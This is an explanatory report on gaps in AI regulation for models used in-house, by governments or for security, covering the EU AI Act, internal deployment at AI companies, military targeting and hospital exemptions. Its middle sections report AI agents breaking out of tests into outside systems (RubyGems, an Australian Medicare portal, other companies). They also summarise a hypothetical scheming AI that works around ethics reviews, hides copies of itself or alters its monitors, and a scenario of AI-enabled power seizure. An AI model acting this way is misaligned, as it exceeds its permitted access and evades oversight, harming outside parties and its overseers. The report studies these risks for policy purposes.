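# Regulatory gaps for AI built in-house or used for state security

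## What does product-safety law cover, and what does it leave out?

Product-safety law requires a manufacturer to show that a toy, a lift or a pressure cooker is safe before selling it, and lets public authorities inspect the product afterwards. The European Union (EU) used this design for its artificial intelligence (AI) law, and American laws on the most capable AI models share several of its assumptions. The design suits AI that a company offers to customers, but it works less well for a model that a company keeps for its own research, a tool that a government department builds for itself, or software that an intelligence service runs in secret. Legislators excluded some of these uses on purpose. Others fall outside the law only because nobody sold anything, and duties under product law usually begin with a sale.

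### How the product-safety model works

European product law follows a common template from 2008, the New Legislative Framework. Ashton (2026), in *European product act*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, describes it as a set of reference provisions that recur in each sector's law and keep those laws consistent. Each sector's law sets out what a product must achieve, and the manufacturer then checks the product against those requirements in a step called conformity assessment. Depending on the product, the manufacturer may do this itself or must use an outside body. If the manufacturer has followed the official technical standards, the authorities presume that the product conforms.

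The manufacturer then prepares technical documentation, draws up an EU declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the product. According to CMS's *2022 Blue Guide*, a law firm's summary of the official guidance, anyone who later modifies a product so heavily that it counts as new must go through the same steps as the original maker. Once the product is on sale, market surveillance authorities, the national inspectors, can test it, demand the documents and order it off the market.

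For most products, no official has approved anything by this point. The manufacturer itself declares that the product complies, and the system relies on the possibility of inspection to deter false declarations. Inspections are fairly rare. Ashton reports that authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 the year before, and that the European Commission, the EU's executive, judges market surveillance "insufficient". Even on four large online marketplaces, where inspectors could simply order the goods, 55% of the toys and small electronics they checked in the spring of 2025 broke the rules.

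*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) contrasts AI rules with those for nuclear plants and medicines. American nuclear plants have inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data, and a company developing a medicine has to file its trial protocols and results before and during testing. In both cases the regulator sees the activity before anything reaches a customer, while product-safety law mostly starts later.

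How much later depends on the date the maker first supplies the product to the market. Ashton notes that the Commission's 2022 evaluation of the framework found this focus too narrow for goods that people repair or recycle, since their compliance may need checking again. More important for AI, the Commission has long held that a manufacturer who makes a product for its own use does not place it on the market, according to Cooley's *The New Blue* (2022), another law firm's reading of the guidance. The assumption seems to be that if there is no customer, there is nobody to protect. That is reasonable for a workbench, but much less obviously so for a system that decides who gets a benefit payment, since the people at risk would not be its buyers anyway.

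### The AI Act as a product law

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, follows this template closely. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the Act's opening articles in the version of 27 July 2026, and most of their vocabulary comes directly from product law.

"Placing on the market" means first supplying an AI system or model on the EU market as part of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. "Putting into service" means supplying an AI system for first use in the EU for its intended purpose, either directly to the user or for the maker's own use. A "provider" develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. Both definitions include public authorities, and one organisation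 can be both provider and deployer.

The AI Act treats AI systems and AI models differently. A model is the trained network, while a system is a working product built around one or more models, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applications. The Act's definition of "putting into service", which refers to own use, covers only systems. For models, the only triggering event is placing on the market. The Act therefore goes further than the general guidance on own-use products for systems, but it is much less clear whether it does so for models.

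The Act places its heaviest product-style duties on high-risk systems. An AI system can qualify as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside assessment under EU product law. A safety component of a medical device is one example. A system can also qualify if it serves a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification, credit scoring, decisions on public benefits or the administration of justice. The provider must show, through a conformity assessment, that the system meets requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. The system then receives the CE marking, which is also used on household appliances.

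Outside assessors have a small part in this. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lists the categories for which assessment bodies can seek official designation. Biometric systems are the only Annex III category on that list, so the provider of a credit-scoring program, for example, assesses its own work.

The Act covers general-purpose AI models in a separate chapter. These are models that show significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other systems. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Some general-purpose models also carry systemic risk, which the Act defines as a risk that is specific to "high-impact capabilities" and has a significant effect on the EU market because of the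 models' reach or the harm they could foreseeably do. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

Capability is hard to measure, so the Act uses the size of the training run as a stand-in. Under Article 51, as reproduced by the data-protection firm DATUREX, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (ten trillion trillion elementary calculations). The Commission can change the figure as algorithms and hardware improve. The threshold is odd for a product law because a developer crosses it inside its own data centre, perhaps months before it has anything to sell.

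The AI Act therefore goes beyond product law. It bans some practices outright, including the use of AI systems for them, and places duties on deployers as well as makers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* states that providers must notify the Commission once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. But most of the Act's duties still depend on someone supplying a system or model.

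### When the duties begin

The Act takes effect in stages, and the Digital Omnibus changed the dates of several. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the current main dates.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
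| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement of the model duties; transparency rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products under existing EU product law |

Providers of large models have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require changes, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also have a model withdrawn or recalled. The Commission describes technical dialogue with the companies as its first tool of choice, and keeps the formal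 powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, the part of the Act that most resembles ordinary product law, do not yet apply at the end of 2026. The Omnibus postponed the duties for systems on the Annex III list from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The reason given was that both the technical standards and the national authorities that are to supervise the rules were behind schedule.

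### Four ways to escape

When people say a use of AI is "not covered", they can mean at least four things, each with a different remedy.

The law may exclude a use altogether, so that none of its duties apply, however dangerous the use. The AI Act excludes AI that serves exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. It also excludes certain scientific research, as well as development work before a product reaches the market. Only legislators can remove an exclusion, and sometimes they cannot do so alone. *Recital 24*, part of the Act's preamble, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, bases the security exclusion partly on the EU treaties, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state.

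A gap can also arise when the law covers an activity in principle but the event that triggers it never occurs. The drafters assumed there would be a sale and did not deliberately exempt activities without one. Kwon and Casper trace this to assumptions that AI rules inherited from product markets, which are that development ends before deployment begins, that harm comes from outside use, and that duties begin at market entry. These assumptions are least suited to what they call internal deployment, where a developer makes an AI system available for use only within its own organisation. A court or the Commission may be able to close part of this gap without new law by reading "own use" broadly.

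An exemption is narrower than an exclusion because the law still covers the use but lifts one or more duties from it. For instance, a system on the Annex III list can avoid high-risk status if it poses no significant risk. The provider makes that judgement itself, but it must document its reasons and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the assessment. The Omnibus also clarified a broad exemption for older systems. If a provider lawfully sells or puts into service even one unit before the high-risk duties begin, it can keep supplying units of the same type without meeting those duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A company that sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling that version for years. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The postponement of the high-risk rules works much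 like an exemption, but it ends automatically.

The remaining possibility is that the duty exists but nobody can check whether it is obeyed, or do much if it isn't. When a product is on sale, customers complain about it, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors take it apart. Kwon and Casper argue that internal use produces no such evidence, and that regulators cannot start an inquiry without information that only an inquiry could force companies to disclose. Enforcement also depends on money and jurisdiction. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites an estimate by the organisation Pour Demain that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, needs at least 160 staff for that work by 2030, and that current plans look inadequate. The Omnibus gave the office power to enter premises, copy records and question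 staff when it supervises systems that a company has built on its own model, but only at premises in the EU. More rules would do little to close this kind of gap, which requires inspectors, access and insiders who are willing to talk.

The four often overlap. An excluded use is usually also an invisible one. But hiring more inspectors would not bring an excluded use under the law, and deleting the exclusion might still leave that use impossible to police.

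### One model, four users

Suppose a company trains a single highly capable model, well above the 10^25 threshold, and four groups come to use it.

Before any customer receives a new AI model, the company's own researchers use it to write code, run experiments and help design its successor, with fewer safeguards than a customer would meet. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) treats the Act's application here as an open question. This use may count as research, which the Act excludes. If it doesn't, there may still have been no event that triggers the Act, because the definition of such events includes own use for systems but not for models. Enforcement would also be a problem, because the Commission would rely largely on the company to report what was happening internally.

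A bank buys access to the model and builds a credit-scoring program on it. Product law was written for this kind of case, and the model has clearly reached the market. The main question for the bank is whether its program is exempt from the high-risk duties, which depends on whether it goes into service before December 2027 and how much the bank changes the design afterwards. Enforcement is also a concern because the bank assesses its own program, but the problem is milder than for the researchers, since rejected borrowers can complain.

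An intelligence agency might run a copy of a company's AI model on a closed network to sift intercepted messages, while a bank uses the same model. Whether the law excludes the agency's copy depends on the word "exclusively". It is unclear whether the exclusion covers the model, the particular system or the particular use, and whether the company keeps any duties for the version it hands over. Either way, an ordinary market inspector is unlikely to have the security clearance to examine it.

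In the final case, a ministry obtains the model's weights (the numbers produced by training), and its own engineers adapt them into a tool for sorting benefit claims. It buys no finished product and sells nothing. It is unclear whether the model triggers the law, and whether the tool does depends on what counts as a public body putting a system into service for its own use. If the ministry legally becomes a provider, its inspector may work for the same government, and it may have years before it must meet the full duties, because the deadline for older public-sector systems is 2030. If its engineers later lend the tool to the border police, who use it partly for security work, the question of whether the law excludes it comes up again.

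## What high-stakes work does AI do without being sold to the public?

Companies disclose more about this kind of work than states do, perhaps because a high figure for work done by AI impresses investors. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in an Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that AI companies have supplied most of the available details about the technology and its risks. But a company decides what to count, and outsiders can rarely repeat the count. Evidence about states comes mainly from journalists, who can reveal facts that officials would rather keep quiet but seldom see the systems in use. Official records are even scarcer and usually show only that an agency paid for something.

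### Models at work before release

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a few cases of companies keeping AI models in-house, including two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. According to OpenAI's own publications, it had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it in March 2023, and it kept Voice Engine, a speech-generating model, in-house for more than a year. The Anthropic case relies on a single employee, who told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. Stix and colleagues concede that they found little public evidence, and these models were much weaker than today's.

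Recent system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a model, show that companies still use models internally before releasing them. Pistillo quotes several from 2026. While Claude Opus 4.6 was still in late-stage training, Anthropic gave its staff successive versions for provisional use, with "increasingly broad uptake". It also used Claude Opus 4.7 "substantially" before release, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 mentions internal use of a pre-final version. None of these passages gives the number of weeks between first internal use and release, so they don't show whether that interval has grown or shrunk since GPT-4. They also cover only models that the company went on to release, because a model kept in-house permanently would have no launch to publish a system card for.

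Sometimes the public can see an internal model's results but cannot use the model. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI published mathematical results from such a model on 6 October 2026. Many of the proofs came with formal versions, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Mathematicians could therefore check the work OpenAI chose to post, but not any work it held back.

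Other internal uses have little to do with research. Stix and colleagues cite an academic paper on a Meta language model that writes software tests for Instagram and Facebook. Kwon and Casper quote Elon Musk's announcement that Grok, the model built by his company xAI, will read every post and watch every video, over 100 million a day, to match users with content. The announcement does not establish how well the system works or whether it runs at that scale. If it does run at that scale, a model decides what a very large audience sees, though none of them bought it for that purpose.

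### AI that helps to build AI

Companies report most fully on the use of AI in their own research. The simplest measure is the share of code that AI writes, which Google put at more than a quarter of its new code in 2024. Kwon and Casper report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a figure of about 90% for his company by January 2026. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports a similar figure from the documents that Anthropic filed in October for its stock market listing. The filing deserves more weight than an interview, because a company that misleads investors in one can face lawsuits. But the share had little room left to rise, and it doesn't measure how much AI decides what code to write.

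Anthropic has since proposed better measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They cover how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps), and how the company divides its computing power. On the first measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that "leading" a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by the human working time they represent and relies partly on ratings by Claude, so the figure will be too high if Claude overrates its own contribution.

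OpenAI has published a longer set of figures. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) appeared in September, and a second post followed on 18 November. The Rundown AI took the October numbers below from the second post.

| Measure at OpenAI | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on delegated tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Success on delegated tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% |
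| Daily agent use by the median researcher, at list prices | over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
| Agent running time, in eight-hour workdays | 3.1 per human workday (mid-August) | 5.7 per researcher per day |

The Rundown AI points out that researchers delegated a different mix of tasks in October than in March, so part of the improvement in success rates may come from people learning what to delegate. The two figures for running time use slightly different bases, and both measure activity rather than output. The Fortune article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported the August figure as more than three days of "research output" per human day, although OpenAI had counted the hours that agents ran.

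People also remained closely involved. OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months to July needed at least one human intervention, and that very little of what agents produced was high-level planning. The agents' abilities are also uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. In interviews for the November post, researchers complained about the agents' judgement and credited humans with the ideas they discussed from the development of the model GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

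These figures all come from the companies themselves. The most detailed outside examination is by METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, at Anthropic's invitation. Over 11 weeks, its researchers reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The study had no control group, and research with less clear goals may not have sped up as much.

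METR's access also came with conditions. It accepts no payment for its work, as Chan and Huamani report, but AI companies have given it free access to their models. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help its competitors. That may well be true, but the redactions mean readers have to take the central finding largely on trust.

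A company's public and private accounts of its in-house AI can differ. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public statement was defensible, but it was more reassuring than the evidence behind it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

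Tests of public models need no company's permission, but they can't show what an unreleased model can do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, another METR study, and concluded that the abilities most useful for AI research are rising fast and getting harder to measure.

### Models that entered other people's systems

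In 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had got into other people's computer systems, mostly during tests. These incidents are the clearest evidence that AI can affect outsiders before anyone sells it to them.

In May, OpenAI models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public repository of software for the Ruby programming language. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not file the incident report the AI Act required, and that the European Commission has acknowledged this. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear of the breach until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident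 "completely unacceptable".

In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July it shut down part of its training system, which it later restored with heavy restrictions. It also paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks after an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On 7 August, preliminary evidence suggested that the model Astra might have what OpenAI classes as critical hacking abilities, and the company moved all work with it into more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59%. Teams used the freed capacity for other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. Restricting one model may therefore slow a company's research much less than it slows work on that model.

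Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reported that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that the models had been told were simulations. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had acted recklessly and had discounted signs that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered a real company's systems during testing (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August). On 18 September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during testing and treated them as part of the exercise.

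Nearly all of these accounts come from the developer that caused the incident. In principle, the victims could give an independent account, which nobody can do for most internal uses. The Medicare case suggests that this check is weak in practice, because the affected government didn't hear from the company for about three months. The disclosures also don't show how common such incidents are, because a company can report only what its own monitoring catches. Several disclosures in one summer may reflect closer attention as well as riskier models.

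### Targeting, defence research and border enforcement

The best-documented military use of a commercial language model involves Anthropic's Claude. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year prototype agreement worth up to $200 million. Separately, Tillipman (2026) writes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that Claude runs on classified networks through the Maven Smart System, a military platform from the data-analysis company Palantir. She cites a Washington Post report that Claude was proposing targets in the American campaign in Iran in early 2026.

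Anyone can verify the award, since it is a government act, but the evidence for Claude's role in targeting comes from press reports. The word "proposed" doesn't show how many of the targets officers accepted or how carefully they checked them. Anthropic says its Pentagon contracts have never included fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. That is compatible with the reports, because a model that suggests a target to an officer is not a fully autonomous weapon. Two further reports, if right, show that the military's use of Claude had gone well beyond a trial. The Post reported that commanders had come to depend on Claude so heavily that the administration would use government powers to keep it if the company tried to withdraw it. The military also reportedly kept using the model in Iran after the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over contract terms.

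Evidence about Israel's targeting systems is thinner. Besliu (2026), in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, writes that Unit 8200, part of Israeli military intelligence, has used facial recognition from the company Corsight, together with Google Photos, to help identify potential targets. Google Photos is a consumer app, so a product already on the market was put to a use that no consumer rule was written for. Corsight, which sells its software, claims that it can recognise people with less than half of the face visible, even in poor images, but this claim includes no error rate under wartime conditions. Besliu mentions the case only briefly and cites no official confirmation.

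Clearview AI, another facial recognition company, is reportedly working closely with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which could mean anything from a pilot project to daily use in arrests. A wrong match could lead to someone's detention, and that person may never learn that software played a part. The people best placed to report errors are therefore unlikely to do so.

In Europe, funding for military AI is easier to trace than its use. Besliu describes two projects under the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research in the EU. FaRADAI received €18 million for AI that can adapt to military settings where data is scarce, and involves several companies, including the defence electronics maker HENSOLDT. EU-GUARDIAN, led by the Spanish company Indra, received €13.5 million and is developing AI to automate the handling of cyber incidents on military networks.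 These are development projects, so the funding shows what the EU wants built, but not what any army uses. No single EU institution has the authority to track the systems once a project ends. A Commission spokesperson told Besliu that the fund supports research and development and "does not go further than that".

Both companies also sell technology with civilian applications. Indra offers IndraMind for both defence operations and civil infrastructure. HENSOLDT makes mission computers that can connect military sensors to the electronics of civilian aircraft, although it says nobody has deployed them for civilian purposes. Neither company has explained what keeps data or tools from military projects out of civilian products.

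### Why internal use might be dangerous in itself

Most of the risks described so far would exist however an organisation acquired its AI, but Stix and colleagues argue that internal deployment by a leading developer also carries risks of its own. They reason that researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable labour, so a model that can do their work may be worth more in-house than on sale. If the first company to reach very capable AI would gain a lasting advantage, it also has a reason to keep its best model away from rivals. Outsiders would then be unable to see the most capable systems for longer, perhaps for as long as they are in use.

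Those systems would also face fewer restrictions than public ones. Developers train public models to refuse harmful requests, but internally they often use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. A system that does research may need to read the company's code and start training runs, and it might be able to alter the tools that monitor it. Companies have weaker commercial reasons to make a tool safe when only their staff will use it. Stix and colleagues admit that this part is speculative, because no public evidence shows what permissions internal systems have.

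The first danger is speed, because better AI makes research faster, which produces better AI, which can then take over more of the research. Stix and colleagues illustrate this with algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. They start from an estimate that efficiency triples every year, growing by a factor of 3^*t* in *t* years. They then suppose that an internal AI system raises the yearly factor from three to nine. The company would then make a year's worth of ordinary progress in six months, since 9^*t* = 3 when *t* = 1/2.

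Tripling the yearly factor from three to nine means research goes twice as fast, since nine is three squared. That is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic eighteen months later. The two numbers measure different things, and METR did not attribute all of the acceleration to AI. Still, the assumption now looks much less extreme than it may have in April 2025.

Runaway progress, in which each generation of AI speeds up the next by more than the last one did, would require more than a single doubling. OpenAI gives reasons to doubt that it will happen. As agents take over the easy tasks, those that are hardest to automate take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck, and a shortage of computing power may also hold research back. Lorica notes, however, that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The evidence therefore supports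 the claim that research is getting faster, but does not yet show that each speed-up will lead to a larger one.

Senior figures at the companies take the possibility seriously. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned of growing dangers from the acceleration and called for mandatory safety rules. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that developers must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. Their warnings carry some weight because they have seen the internal data, although they also have an interest in making their models sound powerful. Meanwhile, their companies are pursuing self-improving AI. In Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of Anthropic's filing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company makes self-improving AI the core of its business plan and tells investors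 that it will lose to rivals without it. This fits Stix and colleagues' account of incentives.

Faster research also makes oversight harder, because a company that replaces its research system as soon as a better one exists has less time to examine each version. Stix and colleagues worry especially about AI systems that covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend, which they call scheming. They imagine a system with the broad task of improving AI research that runs into obstacles such as ethics reviews and legal checks. If it succeeds by working around them, training rewards that success and makes the system more likely to do the same again. Over time it might gather computing power, hide copies of itself, or influence how the company trains its successors.

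This chain depends on a hypothesis called instrumental convergence, which holds that almost any ambitious goal gives a system reasons to acquire resources and avoid being shut down. When Stix and colleagues wrote, researchers had observed scheming only in incompetent forms and in controlled settings. The incidents of 2026 don't add much support for the full scenario, since Anthropic found recklessness and not concealment in its four cases. But they show that an internal system can harm outsiders without any hidden plan, by pursuing a task too aggressively in the wrong place. That could be enough of an argument for regulating internal use.

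The second danger is that people gain too much power, even if the AI does exactly as they ask. In the past, a company that wanted to pull far ahead had to build data centres, which outsiders could see. Stix and colleagues suggest that if AI systems can improve software on their own, progress might accelerate without new data centres to reveal it. A company with a vast workforce of AI systems could outcompete ordinary firms in many industries, and might come to rival states in intelligence analysis or cyber operations. In their most extreme scenario, an executive and a few trusted researchers have exclusive access to the newest system and use it to seize political power. A traditional coup needs many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse, but an AI workforce could make their cooperation unnecessary.

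There are good reasons to doubt how much of this will happen. A technical lead is a long way from control of a government, and Stix and colleagues rely more on a hypothetical scenario than on evidence to connect the two. They also expect companies to hold back their best models, but Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which would be hard to pay for without a great many customers. If computing power limits research, as OpenAI suggests it may, a company trying to race ahead would probably still have to build data centres that others could see.

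Secrecy has not been complete either, since both OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on their internal use of AI in the autumn of 2026. But they did so voluntarily, and Kaplan writes that AI companies rarely share data of the kind he released. Nothing public suggests that any company has the lead that the most extreme scenario requires. However, a company with such a lead that meant to exploit it would have little reason to announce it.

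## What rules apply when an organisation builds AI for its own use?

Under the AI Act, an organisation that builds an AI system and puts it into service for its own use is a provider, even if it never sells the system. This includes an employer that writes its own program to rank job applicants and a bank that builds a credit-scoring model for its own loans.

Pistillo tests this reading against the Act's wording. The Act does not define "supply", but related EU laws use the word to mean making something available. The Act's definition of an AI system also does not distinguish between users inside and outside the organisation. He cautiously concludes that developers who make a system available to their own staff in the EU can fall under the Act. He has AI companies in mind, but the same definitions apply to a bank or a town hall. *Recital 23* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) extends the Act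 to the EU's own institutions. Hiring a contractor doesn't necessarily exempt an organisation, since commissioning a system can also make it the provider.

An organisation that builds its own AI system is therefore usually both its provider and its deployer, and has more duties than if it had bought the system. Those extra duties don't necessarily bring more scrutiny, because there is no separate vendor and customer with some reason to check each other's work.

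The extent of the duties depends on what the system does. Few apply to a program that summarises meetings. More apply to systems that rank applicants, score borrowers, sort emergency patients or decide on benefits, because Annex III classes these purposes as high-risk.

### A city scores welfare claims

Suppose a city's data team builds a tool, trained on past benefit investigations, that gives every welfare claim a fraud score. Caseworkers then investigate the claims with the highest scores. The city starts using the tool in January 2028, a month after the high-risk duties begin. If it had started in November 2027, it would have had until August 2030 to comply.

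The city first classifies the tool. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The city might argue that its tool does none of this and only picks files for a human to read. Article 6 lets a provider opt out of high-risk status when a system merely prepares a human assessment, but not if the system profiles people. A score that predicts dishonesty from a claimant's personal data looks like a clear case of profiling. Annex III also has an exception for detecting financial fraud, but it applies only to the entry on credit scoring.

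So the tool is very probably high-risk, but the city decides this by itself. If it wrongly uses the opt-out, it must at least register the tool and write down its reasons, but if it wrongly concludes that the tool falls outside Annex III, it registers nothing, and outsiders may never learn that the classification was questionable.

If the city classifies the tool correctly, it must then manage the tool's risks, examine the training data for bias, keep logs and make sure that people can oversee the results. The data need particular care because records of past investigations show whom caseworkers chose to suspect, and a model can learn those suspicions as if they were facts about fraud. Like most Annex III providers, the city then carries out the conformity assessment itself. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), which national authorities wrote for makers of medical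 AI, describes this as internal control, with no notified body (an outside assessor designated by a government). The city's own staff check the tool against the requirements, sign the declaration and add the CE marking, without anyone outside the city reading the file.

Before the tool goes live, the city also enters it in an EU database, once as provider and again as a public-sector deployer. Nobody has to approve the entries. Most of the database is public, so a journalist or a welfare charity could use it to find out that the tool exists and roughly how it works, but not to examine the model or its training data.

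The last step before launch is the fundamental-rights impact assessment under Article 27. The city sets out how it will use the tool, which groups the tool is likely to affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee its results and how people can complain. Data protection law may require a similar assessment. The city must send the assessment's results to the national market surveillance authority, which is the first time it has to send a regulator anything about the tool's risks. But the authority does not have to approve the assessment, and the city can launch the tool without waiting for a reply.

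More outside checks are possible after launch. The authority can demand documents and investigate. The city must report serious incidents and tell claimants that a high-risk system is used in decisions about them. Claimants can complain to the authority, and someone who loses a benefit can ask for an explanation of the tool's role. But someone whom the city investigated for months and then cleared may have no decision to challenge, even though wrongful investigations could be the tool's most common harm. Each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies.

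The rules differ slightly for banks and private employers. A bank must carry out the fundamental-rights assessment before using AI to score individuals' credit. Its usual financial supervisor will generally enforce the AI Act too, so an inspector who already knows the bank may look at the model. A private employer that builds its own hiring tool normally doesn't have to carry out this assessment. It must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them, but this does little for rejected applicants.

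### How hospitals may make their own devices

European medical device law covered in-house production before the AI Act existed. Hospitals often need devices that no company sells, such as a test calibrated for children when the commercial version suits only adults. Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation lets health institutions in the EU make and use such devices without most of the duties of a commercial manufacturer. The devices need no CE marking or assessment by a notified body, but the institution must meet a set of conditions, which the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023) explains one by one.

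The device must still meet the regulation's general safety and performance requirements, and the hospital must make it under an appropriate quality management system. The hospital may not transfer the device to another legal entity or manufacture it on an industrial scale. The law does not define "industrial scale", so authorities must weigh volume, commercial aspects and the manufacturing process case by case.

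The most distinctive condition is that the hospital must show in its files that no equivalent device on the market can meet its patients' specific needs at the right level of performance. Saving money doesn't count as a reason to build in-house. If a suitable commercial device appears later, the hospital should begin moving to it.

The hospital must also publish a declaration that identifies each device and explains any safety requirement the device doesn't fully meet. It has to document each device's design, manufacture and performance, learn from its clinical use and correct faults. National authorities can ask for this information, including the hospital's reasons for making the device, and may restrict particular types of device. National law largely determines whether the hospital must report incidents.

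Software that a hospital writes for its own doctors counts as an in-house device, even if they use it remotely, but an app that patients use at home does not. A hospital can also come under Article 5(5) by giving a commercial device a new purpose. That could matter for AI, because a hospital might easily start using a general research tool for diagnosis.

These conditions may soon loosen. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a wider reform of the rules for medical devices and in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples such as blood or tissue. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would keep the strict conditions "in principle" but change several of them.

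| Subject | Rule today | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | The device stays within one legal entity | Another health institution may receive it if public health, patient health or patient safety justifies this |
| Equivalent product on the market | The hospital must show that none meets its patients' needs | The condition stays for medical devices, with a long transition once a rival appears, but ends for in vitro diagnostics |
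| Paperwork | Documentation and a public declaration | Fewer documents, especially for accredited laboratories |
| Who qualifies | Health institutions | Also central laboratories that make tests solely for clinical trials |

The reform is not yet law. EPR's *Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU Presents Progress Report* shows that in June 2026 national governments broadly supported the proposal but had more work to do before they could agree a position. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the European Parliament's health committee has since backed a version that largely keeps the Commission's text. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the full Parliament would vote in December.

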